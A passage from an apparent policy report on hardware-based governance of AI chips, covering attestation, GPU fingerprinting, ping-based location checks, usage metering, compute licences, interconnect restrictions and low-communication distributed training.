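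If a chip goes missing, the maker can revoke its certificate. Customers who check attestation before sending their data would then refuse to use it. But a revoked chip still works, and a smuggler who trains models privately doesn't need to pass a customer's check. A chip that stops responding to attestation requests may be broken, in storage or in another country. The rule would therefore need to require owners to keep their chips responding and to report those they retire.

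A regulator learns almost nothing from attestation about how a chip is used. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier can return, including the hardware model, firmware and driver versions, a unique identifier, certificate status, and whether secure boot and debugging are enabled. It has no field for location, workload or the amount of computation done. The closest it comes to describing a cluster is an optional list of a GPU's connections to NVSwitches, the chips that link GPUs within a system.

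### Why the upper tier depends on identity

Timing a chip's reply shows that some device is near a server, but not which device. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that unless the chip has to prove its identity, its owner could move it and leave a decoy to answer.

Usage metering has the same weakness. A meter reading has little value unless the chip signs it, because the owner could submit a reading from an idle chip instead of a busy one. The reading also needs a nonce, so that an old reading can't pass as new, and a firmware measurement to show that nobody has altered the meter's software. An interconnect restriction that admits only approved neighbours requires chips to recognise one another. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using encrypted links between components to verify how a cluster is put together, and the components would need keys for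 those links.

Location checks and operation counting depend on identity and attestation, but a chip can prove its identity without either. Any sensible upper tier therefore includes the lower one, which is the technical argument for putting identity and attestation lowest. This argument doesn't determine how low the boundary should be, which depends on how useful it is to recognise weaker chips.

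Another reason to err on the low side is that a maker can often add software to a chip after selling it, but can't fuse a secret key into it. If a regulator sets the boundary at 4,800 and later wants to locate chips rated at 4,000, the ones already sold will have no certified keys to build on.

### If someone extracts the key

Someone with physical access to a chip, specialist equipment and enough skill may be able to extract its private key. Nvidia's protections cover software attacks and basic physical ones, but Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. That limit is reasonable for the commercial purpose of protecting a customer's data in somebody else's data centre, but a governance rule has to deal with the possibility that the person holding the chip may want to cheat.

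An ordinary computer that has the chip's key can answer as if it were the chip. The registry would show a healthy H200 at its declared site while the real one worked elsewhere, and no duplicate would appear as long as only the computer replied. The on-site challenge would also fail to detect the substitution, because the computer could answer without forwarding the challenge to the chip.

Because each chip has its own key, a smuggler who wants to hide 3,000 chips has to extract 3,000 keys, unless the chips share a flaw that makes extraction easy. Such a flaw would be serious, since makers generally can't patch hardware after manufacture. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, as nuclear inspectors do with seals and cameras. This seems about right for the middle band, since it would deter a commercial reseller who expects inspections,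 though probably not a government determined to hide a cluster.

### Recognising a chip without a key

Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by its physical peculiarities instead of a stored secret. No two chips are exactly alike, even if they are the same model. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used these small variations to tell apart devices that earlier browser-tracking methods could not distinguish. This threatens privacy, as the paper warned, but the same variations could help an inspector identify a GPU.

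Tee and Happel's method builds on a 2025 technique by Hohentanner and colleagues in which parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip and is recorded as the fingerprint. Tee and Happel added a seed, a number that determines which threads take part and how long each one waits, so one chip produces a different fingerprint for each seed. Before sale, the maker would record each chip's fingerprints for many secret seeds. Later, the verifier would send one of the seeds, time the reply and compare the result with the record. An owner couldn't prepare the answer in advance without knowing the seed.

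They tested the method on 24 H200s rented from a cloud provider, running it ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the registered record and two as later checks. The program matched each check to the closest registered fingerprint, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding values. It picked the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval: 97.3% to 99.5%). When it ran the function twice and kept the better match, accuracy was 100% (interval: 98.5% to 100%). A further test on 8 GPUs with 16 seeds confirmed that different seeds give clearly different fingerprints.

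These are good results for an early test, but the program always chose among 24 known chips, which made the task easier. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how often it would accept an unknown chip, or how well it would identify one chip among hundreds of thousands of H200s. Tee and Happel call for larger trials, and for tests of whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts, ageing and temperature changes. Encouragingly, *DRAWNAPART* found its fingerprints robust to changing conditions, though it used a different method on PCs and phones.

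Speed is a harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while location checks depend on differences of a millisecond or so. An owner who made the function 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal at the speed of light to travel to a chip more than 4,000 kilometres away and back. An owner who could simulate the chip quickly enough could pass the check without it. Tee and Happel acknowledge both risks and suggest developing many different functions, so that breaking one would not be enough to defeat the check.

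Registering a chip for daily checks over five years, with no seed used twice, would require about 1,800 seeds. Recording them at eight runs per seed would occupy the chip for nearly twelve hours before sale. Weekly checks would cut that to less than two hours.

Fingerprinting is more promising as a supplement to the key than as a replacement. A fingerprint identifies the chip but doesn't measure its firmware, so it can't provide attestation. But it could expose a computer that responds with an extracted key. Because fingerprinting needs only software, it might also provide some identification for gaming cards and older chips that have no certified key. For chips already sold, someone trustworthy would first have to record the fingerprints on site.

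## The upper tier: location verification and usage metering

A chip that can prove its identity can also help prove where it is and how much work it has done. In the running example, only chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more must provide these proofs. Location verification uses the key that the lower tier already requires, plus some software and a network of servers. Usage metering needs protected counters, and Ansari lists it among the mechanisms that still lack a working prototype.

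### Turning a delay into a distance

The leading method times a signal. A server at a known place, which researchers call a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with its private key, and the server measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds limits the chip's distance *d* from the server:

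*d* ≤ 200 × *t* / 2 kilometres

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. The chip is probably much nearer, because cables rarely run straight and every router adds a little delay. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a direct radio link could raise the limit to 1,500 kilometres.

Each server's reply time gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be inside all of the circles. Suppose an owner declares that a group of H200s is in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore receives a reply from one of them in 5 milliseconds. That chip is within 500 kilometres of Singapore. It can't be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away, but it could still be in Indonesia. If a second server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 1 millisecond, the chip is within 100 kilometres of the city and therefore in Malaysia.

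The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, studied this method for AI chips in 2024. Its paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* distinguishes locating a chip anywhere in the world from the easier task of showing that it is not in a restricted country. Export enforcement mostly requires the second, which can often be done with a handful of well-placed servers.

An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its replies or sending them through a distant relay, but this only enlarges the circles within which the chip could be. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if the measurements can't exclude a restricted country, the regulator could assume the chip is there. To make the chip look nearer, the owner would have to find a faster route or extract the chip's key and answer from another machine.

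That protection depends on treating each delay as an upper limit on distance. Some geolocation systems use the delay to estimate the distance, and an owner can shift the estimate by adding different delays to its replies to different servers. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) cites research in which attackers who could both add and remove delay forged a position to within a few tens of kilometres of their target. They could remove delay because ping and traceroute, the standard tools for testing a network connection, do not protect the timing from tampering. Requiring a signed reply to an unpredictable challenge blocks the simplest method, which is to send the reply before the challenge arrives.

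### Calibration and precision

The physical limit is often too loose to be useful. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds seldom comes from anywhere near 1,000 kilometres away. An unsigned implementation plan, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how to tighten the limit. Landmark servers first ping one another over known distances. The operator then draws a curve that about 95% of the measured pairs fall below, and uses it to find the greatest likely distance for any delay. Each server pings the chip perhaps twenty times and keeps the fastest reply, which congestion affected least.

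The tighter circles are sometimes wrong, since about one pair in twenty lies above the curve. If ten servers made independent errors at that rate, the chance that at least one circle would exclude an honest chip would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The errors are probably not independent, but a practical system still has to tolerate some circles that contradict the rest. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) presents a protocol built for this, which also withstands some dishonest servers. The protocol located targets to within 100 kilometres over a large fraction of the area tested, mainly in the United States.

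An owner can also exploit the calibration to cheat. Suppose that on the public internet a 10-millisecond reply normally means a distance of at most 600 kilometres. An owner who rents dark fibre, spare cable with no other traffic on it, might reply in the same time from nearly 1,000 kilometres away. But no fibre could carry a reply from a chip 2,000 kilometres away in under 10 milliseconds. Private lines are therefore a serious problem near a border but a much smaller one in Malaysia.

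IAPS puts the precision of delay-based methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. The better published results are near the lower end. According to the unsigned plan, Kohls and Diaz reached 100 kilometres in Europe in 2022 with 80 servers, and the *BFT-PoLoc* team needed 450 servers for similar precision in the United States. Both places have dense, well-connected networks. O'Gara and colleagues list the precision achievable in and around restricted countries as an open question. Hanoi, for example, is only about 150 kilometres from China. Mark Dalton points out in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critique published by R Street Institute, that smugglers could deliberately put chips where the location estimate is ambiguous.

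GPS is far more precise, usually to within 100 metres, but IAPS estimates that faking a GPS signal can cost as little as $200. GPS also works poorly inside data centres. For sites near a border, the unsigned plan suggests adding an antenna that receives authenticated satellite signals, which are harder to forge.

### Pings compared with inspections

The fullest comparison of methods is *Tracking AI Chips* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen (2026). Feldgoise explained its findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, which includes an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

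The Georgetown team required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and judged five categories by those criteria:

- physical inspections;
- mail-in inspections;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools; and
- geolocation, which covers satellite positioning, methods that infer a place from the networks a chip connects to, and pings.

Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. Video is hard to secure, for example, because an owner could stage a remote tour or use AI to generate the footage (Avellar, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

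The team compared the two surviving methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modelling what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is less surprising than the number of scenarios suggests, because a server can repeat a ping at almost no cost, while each inspection requires staff and travel. The comparison also measures only detection, so it doesn't account for an inspector's ability to open the rack and establish what is missing, when a late reply to a ping only gives investigators a lead.

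Feldgoise therefore recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results, and says that pings have serious limitations, including that they work only on a chip that has power and a connection. Avellar notes that they reveal little about where chips are during shipping and warehousing, before anyone installs them. If a smuggler diverts a crate on the way to its first buyer, the only sign from the pings will be a missing reading. The regulator needs to set a deadline for each exported chip's first report and have some way to deal with buyers who miss it.

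### What location checks cost

IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, or under $10 per chip if spread over 100,000 chips. According to Ansari, the estimate assumes several dozen landmark servers. Dalton cites a range of 39 to 500 from the Georgetown report. A dense network could therefore cost considerably more, though operators can rent the servers from existing cloud companies.

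A chip that already has a certified key may need no new parts. The Georgetown team considered having hardware, firmware or ordinary software sign the replies. Dalton reports that they found software the cheapest and least secure option, and that hardware was the most secure but would not help with chips already in use. They recommended firmware. Some chips under export control lack the secure enclave (a protected area for keys and sensitive code) that the method relies on, so firmware alone would not cover every existing chip.

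Dalton objects mainly on security grounds. He argues that giving the enclave a path to the network would defeat its purpose, which is to isolate secrets from the rest of the machine. The landmark servers would also give attackers a new target with a route to every tracked chip. The first problem looks manageable because, in the unsigned plan, the host computer's main processor handles the connection and passes messages to the AI chip, which only signs them. The chip then needs no internet connection of its own, though the signing code must still handle outside input safely. The servers are harder to defend. An attacker could flood them with traffic or tamper with their clocks, and the usual remedy is to use many servers and repeat the measurements.

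### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that it says verifies the location and identity of its products for export compliance. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company introduced the tool in 2025 and offers it free as an open-source project. The tool shows owners where their GPUs are, monitors the GPUs' health and uses cryptography to check their integrity.

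Nvidia says the tool monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, less than a quarter of the number of chips that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Its use has so far been optional, so the monitored GPUs are unlikely to include many smuggled ones. Nvidia now plans to require it of cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, and will continue to check some sites in person.

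Fleet Intelligence shows that a maker can run location software across a large fleet at a price owners accept. It is weaker evidence that such software would catch a determined smuggler, because the maker operates the service and the owner controls the network and the host machines. A government scheme would at least need access to the raw timings.

### What a usage meter counts

A chip's location does not indicate how its owner uses it. A warehouse of B200s could be training one very large model, serving thousands of customers or sitting idle.

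O'Gara and colleagues list the quantities that a usage meter could track, adapting a table from a 2024 study by Kulp and colleagues.

| Quantity | Activity it reflects |
|---|---|
| Use of floating-point units | Matrix multiplication at high accuracy |
| Use of integer units | Matrix multiplication at high speed |
| Data moved to and from memory | Reading weights, intermediate results and training data |
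| Data exchanged with other AI chips | Training or running a model across several chips |
| Data exchanged with the host computer | Saving copies of a model, loading data, distributed training |
| Energy consumed | How hard the hardware is working |
| Clock cycles | How hard the hardware is working |

Counting arithmetic operations comes closest to the quantity used in laws on large training runs, but the count has to account for number formats, as TPP does. The B300 performs about six times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 16, so a meter that counted every operation equally would run about six times as fast at 4 bits. Each reading should therefore record the bit length too.

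O'Gara and colleagues describe a 2024 design by Petrie, who prefers to measure usage in clock cycles. They are easy to count, relatively hard to tamper with and a fair proxy for the arithmetic in training. Multiplying the number of cycles by the most operations the chip can perform in one cycle gives an upper bound on the operations performed. If the chip averages 40% of its peak speed, the upper bound is two and a half times the true figure. A regulator who only wants to know that a run stayed below a limit can accept that error, but an owner whose run was well below the limit might have trouble proving it.

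Comparing readings from several meters can help detect faults. If a chip reports heavy energy use but almost no arithmetic, either its workload is unusual or one of its meters is faulty.

### Protecting the count

A useful meter must be hard to reset, so it needs a counter that only goes up and keeps its value when the power is off. The owner must also be unable to alter a reading after the chip produces it, which requires a signature. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a protected part of the chip collects and signs the measurements.

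Ansari compares three designs:

- **Many small blocks.** Petrie proposes security circuits spread across the chip, each controlling some essential logic. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat a large number of blocks, but all of them are exposed on the chip's surface.
- **One guarded processor.** The flexHEG design would leave the counting to its separate, sealed processor. A single enclosure is easier to harden, but breaking it defeats the whole system. Nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip.
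- **Existing counters.** The H100 already tracks arithmetic, instructions, memory accesses, data transfers and power. Using these counters would be the cheapest option and the weakest, because Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can reach them.

Ansari recommends adapting the existing counters for domestic rules with cooperative companies, and reserving the guarded processor for international verification, where a government might cheat. A graduated requirement could divide chips the same way, although the risk of cheating depends more on the owner than on the chip's speed.

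### Licences that run out

A meter can also enforce a limit. Under the licensing schemes that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip works at full speed only while it has an unused allowance of computation:

1. A licence provider, which might be a regulator, writes a short digital file stating the chip's identifier, a licence number and the amount of work allowed. The provider signs the file with its private key.
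2. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that nobody can rewrite.
3. The chip confirms that the identifier is its own and that the licence number is higher than that of the last licence it accepted.
4. The meter subtracts from the allowance as the chip works.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new licence.

The signature prevents forgery, the identifier keeps an owner from copying one licence to many chips, and the rising number prevents reuse of old licences. The owner can carry the file to the chip by hand, so the scheme, unlike pings, works without an internet connection. Intel already sells something similar, Intel On Demand, which unlocks certain functions of a chip when the customer buys a licence. In one proposal that Ansari cites, a chip with an expired licence would fall to 1% of its normal performance.

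The size of the allowance determines how much computing a thief gets. A B200 running at its full 16-bit speed performs about 5.8 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days. If someone stole 10,000 of them just after a monthly renewal, the remaining allowances would cover about 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than half of the 2023 executive order's reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Weekly licences would cut the total to about 1.4 × 10²⁵, but honest owners would have to renew four times as often, and a fault at the provider would be more likely to halt their work.

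Licences could also make location checks enforceable, because the provider could refuse to renew the licence of a chip whose location it couldn't verify. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to this kind of remote control is political. A country whose chips need licences from another government gives that government a way to shut down its data centres. If several governments issued the licences jointly, the fear of a shutdown might be reduced, but nobody has worked out in detail how they would do this. The running example avoids the problem by requiring a record of use instead of a licence.

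### How far each feature is from use

Ansari rates only software-based location checks as near-term. Location checks built into the hardware, with strong protection against tampering, still need research and development, as does metering.

On location verification, O'Gara and colleagues ask how to keep false alarms from disrupting honest owners, whether the protocols can serve millions of chips, and how to check data centres that deliberately have no outside connection. Their research questions on metering are more basic, and include which quantities to count, how to count them securely, and whether the measures would still work if a developer changed its training methods to deceive them. Licensing adds a practical problem, since licences would have to be checked across hundreds of thousands of chips.

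A regulator could probably answer the location questions by running a trial with willing owners. The metering questions affect the chip's design, so mistakes would be much harder to correct after sale.

### Adding up a training run

Suppose every chip in a cluster has a sound meter. If *m*ᵢ is the reading on chip *i*, the total for a run is

*C* = Σ (*m*ᵢ at the end − *m*ᵢ at the start)

The sum must include every chip that took part. A meter records what one chip did, but not which model it was working on, so the developer could leave some chips out of its report. O'Gara and colleagues call this selective reporting. They want a verifiable record of which chips were connected.

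The regulator can avoid part of the problem by adding up the operations performed by every chip the developer owns. If the total for a year is below 10²⁶, no run on those chips within that year exceeded that limit. This works only if the developer doesn't also rent chips elsewhere. A total above the limit is less informative, since it could come from one large run, many small ones or ordinary service to customers.

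Software that recognises types of work could help separate these cases. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. Nobody has tested them systematically against developers who try to disguise a training run, and their accuracy drops when developers spread the work over several cloud providers.

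The running example leaves a much larger gap, because H200s have no meters and their work isn't counted in the total. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, about 32,500 H200s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days without being metered. In a cluster with equal numbers of B200s and H200s, the H200s would supply about 31% of the peak capacity. A developer could keep its reported total under a limit by moving part of the work to them.

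The missing meters matter much less for smaller fleets. Running nonstop at full 16-bit speed, 3,000 H200s would perform about 9.4 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, so a regulator with a complete registry could rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations in that time just by counting the chips. With 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the maximum speed, the fleet could reach 10²⁶ in about six months, and the chip count alone could not rule out a run longer than that.

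### Which tier suits each feature

The case for confining location checks to the top tier is weak. They cost little per chip once the chip has an identity, so their best threshold is close to the point where they become useful. Smuggling becomes worthwhile where export controls begin, and one export-control threshold for data-centre chips is a TPP of 4,800, the lower boundary of the running example. Under that example's rules, an inspector who found a diverted H200 could recognise it but could not have detected remotely that it had moved.

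The H200 apparently cannot attest outside confidential-computing mode, but this is less of an obstacle for location verification than for firmware checks. An owner can change firmware in minutes, while moving thousands of chips to another country takes days at least. Restarting the chips every month or so for a location check might be enough.

Extending the checks to the middle band would mean more false alarms. If that band held a million chips and 0.1% of monthly checks wrongly flagged a chip, the regulator would get 1,000 false alarms a month. But chips in one building share a network route, so a single inquiry could clear hundreds of them. The unsigned plan also recommends flagging a chip only after suspicious readings persist for hours or days.

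Gaming cards are a better reason for restraint. The RTX 4090 is in the middle band, but many of its owners are private individuals, and a government record of where their computers are would be far more intrusive than a list of data centres. It makes sense to require location checks on data-centre chips from the lower boundary upward and to exempt consumer cards. The top tier could add stronger checks, such as tamper-resistant hardware or satellite antennas at sites near a border.

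The case for a high threshold is stronger for metering than for location verification. Metering hardware is years away, and a design mistake could affect every chip that includes it. Meter readings are also more sensitive than location data. A series of them could show when a developer began a large run, how long it lasted and what share of its chips sat idle, which would be useful to competitors. For the owner of a few hundred H200s, a meter would expose these details while giving the regulator almost no information beyond what a chip count would provide.

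A usage meter's value depends on the size of the fleet, which a threshold based on chip performance ignores. Readings from 50,000 H200s would be far more useful than those from a dozen B200s, yet only the B200s would have to carry meters. Cloud billing records and electricity meters could fill some of the gap, and Ansari rates both as usable now. However, billing records don't cover chips that a developer runs in its own buildings, and electricity use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing.

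A regulator could also require mid-range data-centre chips to include a counter that stays off unless the chip joins a large fleet. Petrie estimates that the silicon would be cheap, but designers of mid-range chips would have to pay for engineering and testing even if most of the counters never ran. Until someone has demonstrated a secure meter, it seems better to require one only in the top tier and to use registries, billing records and the chips' existing counters for large fleets of H200s.

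## Interconnect restrictions and the combining of many mid-range chips

An interconnect restriction could make it harder for a developer to pool thousands of unmetered H200s. In the running example, however, the restriction applies to chips in the top band, which already have meters.

### Why chips exchange data during training

In the most common arrangement for large training runs, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples. At the end of a step, each group has an update, a list with one small correction for each of the model's weights. The groups average their lists and apply the result, so all the copies stay identical. The chips within a group divide the model among themselves and exchange intermediate results many times per step, which requires even faster links.

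At two bytes per correction, one update to a model with 100 billion weights is 200 gigabytes. The time to send it over a single connection varies widely with the connection's speed.

| Connection | Gigabytes per second | Time to send 200 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links between H200s (both directions added together) | 900 | 0.2 seconds |
| Fast data-centre network card | 50 | 4 seconds |
| Proposed cap on traffic outside an approved group | 1 | 3.3 minutes |
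| Internet line of 1 gigabit a second | 0.125 | 27 minutes |

A delay matters more when the training step is short. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). A step of 16 million tokens therefore needs about 10¹⁹ operations, which 10,000 H200s at 40% of peak speed would finish in 2.4 seconds. A 4-second exchange would more than double the length of the step, and a 27-minute one would leave the chips idle over 99% of the time. Real clusters lose much less time because they send parts of the update over many connections at once and keep computing while they do.

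### Bandwidth caps and fixed sets

A bandwidth cap limits how much data a chip can send per second, regardless of what it is connected to. Nvidia has sold chips with a mild cap, such as the A800, an A100 whose links ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. At that speed the 200-gigabyte update still takes only half a second. A much lower cap would obstruct large runs, but it would also slow a laboratory with eight chips in one server.

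In the 2024 RAND report *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Kulp and colleagues proposed a more selective restriction called the fixed set. The maker assembles chips into a pod, where they communicate at full speed with one another but very slowly with everything else. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chips test for unauthorised changes, such as new firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if they find any. This complicates repairs, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and a replacement is hard to distinguish from an unauthorised chip. How to add a replacement securely is still an open question.

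A later design, the adjustable cap, has no permanent pod. Each chip checks the identity of any chip that tries to exchange data with it, and connects to no more than a set number. A regulator can raise or lower that number after the chips are sold. Encryption could enforce the limit. If every chip encrypts all the data it sends to other chips, whoever issues the decryption keys decides how many chips can work together.

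The H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic to its host computer. O'Gara and colleagues expect that NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, would need encryption circuits of its own. Chipmakers have a commercial reason to add them, because encrypted links also protect a customer's model from theft.

Restricting direct links between chips is of little use if a chip can pass data to its host computer, which can forward it over an ordinary network to another chip's host. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to the host connection, although the chip also needs that connection to load its work. Another weakness they identify is that an owner may be able to join two pods by compromising only a few chips and using them as a bridge for the averaged updates, whereas hiding a run from usage meters requires defeating the meter on every chip involved.

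The size of the pod also matters. Ansari traces the proposed cap of 1 gigabyte a second to a BIS request for public comment. If each of *n* chips in a pod can send *b* gigabytes a second to the outside, the pod can send an update of *S* gigabytes in

*T* = *S* / (*n* × *b*) seconds

With *b* = 1, a pod of eight chips needs 25 seconds for the 200-gigabyte update, while a pod of 256 needs 0.8 seconds, short enough for fairly ordinary training. A cap on the pod's total traffic would be much stricter than a cap on each chip. Ansari found no published analysis of which bandwidth limits would stop frontier training while still permitting other large-scale computing.

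### Training methods that communicate rarely

Researchers at Google DeepMind published a training method in 2023 that makes slow links far less of an obstacle. It is called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", and works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and trains its own copy of the model for *H* steps.
2. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones.
3. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
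4. They apply the average to the old weights as if it were one large update, and start the next round.

Exchanging data once every *H* steps divides the total traffic by *H*. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the original experiments went up to 500 steps with only a small loss of performance. Later versions send the model in fragments while training continues, and use as few as 4 bits to correct each weight. Suppose several sites, each with 10,000 H200s, are training the 100-billion-weight model. At 2.4 seconds per step, 500 steps take 20 minutes. An update with 4 bits per weight could cross the 1-gigabit line in under seven minutes, so the sites would never have to wait for it.

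*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across real data centres in four US regions, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The proposed cap of 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) a second would allow a single chip more traffic than those connections carried. A larger model needs proportionally more bandwidth, but a pod would have many chips to share the load. A cap at that level would therefore do little to stop a well-run project with several large sites.

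*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest training run over the public internet. Anyone with suitable chips could help train the 72-billion-weight model, on about 1.1 trillion tokens, in return for rewards. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, most of them with eight B200s, so about 160 chips worked on the model at a time. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 corrections to the weights, at 2 bits each, and carried the rest over to later rounds. Each round had 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, which kept the chips busy 94.5% of the time. Training INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model from 2024, kept up to 112 H100s busy 82% of the time.

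On standard tests, Covenant-72B did about as well as K2, a 65-billion-weight model trained in an ordinary data centre. It scored 67.1% to K2's 65.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6% to K2's 82.9% on HellaSwag, which tests common sense. The comparison is approximate because the two models used different training data. Covenant-72B was also small by frontier standards. Training it took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/200 of 10²⁶.

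When copies of a model synchronise less often, the chips spend less time idle, but the copies learn less from the same computation. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured both effects on a 1.5-billion-weight model, using eight nodes with very slow connections. When the nodes synchronised every 100 steps, they were busy 36% of the time. Synchronising every 1,000 steps raised this to 85%, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 18.65 to 28.17.

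The loss also grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI calculates that training across eight sites instead of one is like dividing the training computation by 1.5, and that 10,000 sites might need six times as much computation as a single cluster. These figures may be too pessimistic for large models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compared training on eight separate groups of chips with standard training, using models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. The results were about equal at each size, and the method compared better with standard training as the models grew, but even the largest model was far smaller than frontier models.

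Epoch AI doubts that projects training models over the internet will catch up with the frontier this decade. The largest training runs by these projects had used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier runs, though their total computation was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. Epoch AI expects the main obstacle to be gathering enough chips, and is fairly optimistic about bandwidth.

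A company that already owns several large data centres doesn't have that obstacle. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats such companies separately from online communities. The companies are the more serious problem for a graduated requirement. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

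### Replacing strong chips with weaker ones

The number of chips needed for a run of *C* operations is

*N* = *C* / (*u* × *s* × *t*)

where *s* is the chip's peak speed, *u* is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and *t* is the length of the run in seconds. The table uses 10²⁶ operations, 40% utilisation, 100 days and 16-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Band | Chips needed | Power for the chips alone | Assumed price per chip | Total cost |
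|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Top | 12,900 | 13 MW | $40,000 | $0.7 billion |
| H200 | Middle | 29,200 | 20 MW | $30,000 | $1.3 billion |
| H20 | Bottom | 195,500 | 78 MW | $12,000 | $4.6 billion |

The prices are assumed round numbers, since real prices vary by buyer and volume. The totals include $10,000 per chip for its share of the server and network, plus four years of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity cost includes an extra 50% for the servers and cooling.

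On these assumptions, few buyers would choose H200s to avoid paying for the top band's features. Switching would save money only if the features added more than $43,000 to the cost of each B200, which is more than the chip's assumed price. Moving from H200s to H20s makes even less financial sense. A chip just below the 4,800 boundary would be twice as fast as an H20, but a buyer would still need about 96,000 of them.

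If an interconnect restriction reduced a B200's useful output by more than about 44%, unrestricted H200s would be cheaper for the same run. Because it could slow the chip, the interconnect restriction is the most likely of the five features in the running example to push lawful buyers into the band below. Falling H200 prices could have the same effect, since H200s selling for about $11,000 would match a new B200 on cost even if the features were free.

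Other buyers might switch regardless of price. A company may already own H200s, or may not want a regulator to see its meter readings. A government may distrust any chip with foreign-designed controls, or may be unable to buy the best chips.

China has had to build large systems from weaker chips for that last reason. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips, each with a TPP of about 12,500, which would put them in the middle band. Together they perform about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 180,000 trillion for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. Each Ascend chip can send nearly 400 gigabytes a second to the others, so the design depends on the kind of links that an interconnect restriction would limit.

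The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's system draws about 560 kilowatts, almost four times as much as Nvidia's rack, and contains nearly 7,000 optical transceivers. It uses about 2.3 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's rack does. A country with enough electricity and a strong reason to avoid American chips can accept that much extra power use.

The penalty grows with the size of the training run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that adding GPUs increases the data that must move every second, and estimates that runs above 2 × 10²⁸ operations can't be completed efficiently within three months. A cluster of weaker chips should reach its limit sooner because it needs more chips to do the same arithmetic.

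A developer can also mix strong and weak chips. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained one model on two types of Google's own AI chips. The slowest groups ran 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers then added a further 10% of random variation in speed. A central program collected pieces of the model from whichever groups were ready, so no group had to wait for the others. The run matched the test results of a version in which all the groups waited. It also kept every group busy, whereas utilization was 84% when they waited. A developer could combine metered B200s with unmetered H200s in the same way.

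### Restricting mid-range chips instead

There is a good argument for moving the interconnect restriction down to the middle band. If every B200 has a reliable meter, the regulator can add up the readings no matter how the owner connects the chips. H200s would have no meters, so a limit on how many can work together would be the only built-in obstacle to a large unmetered run.

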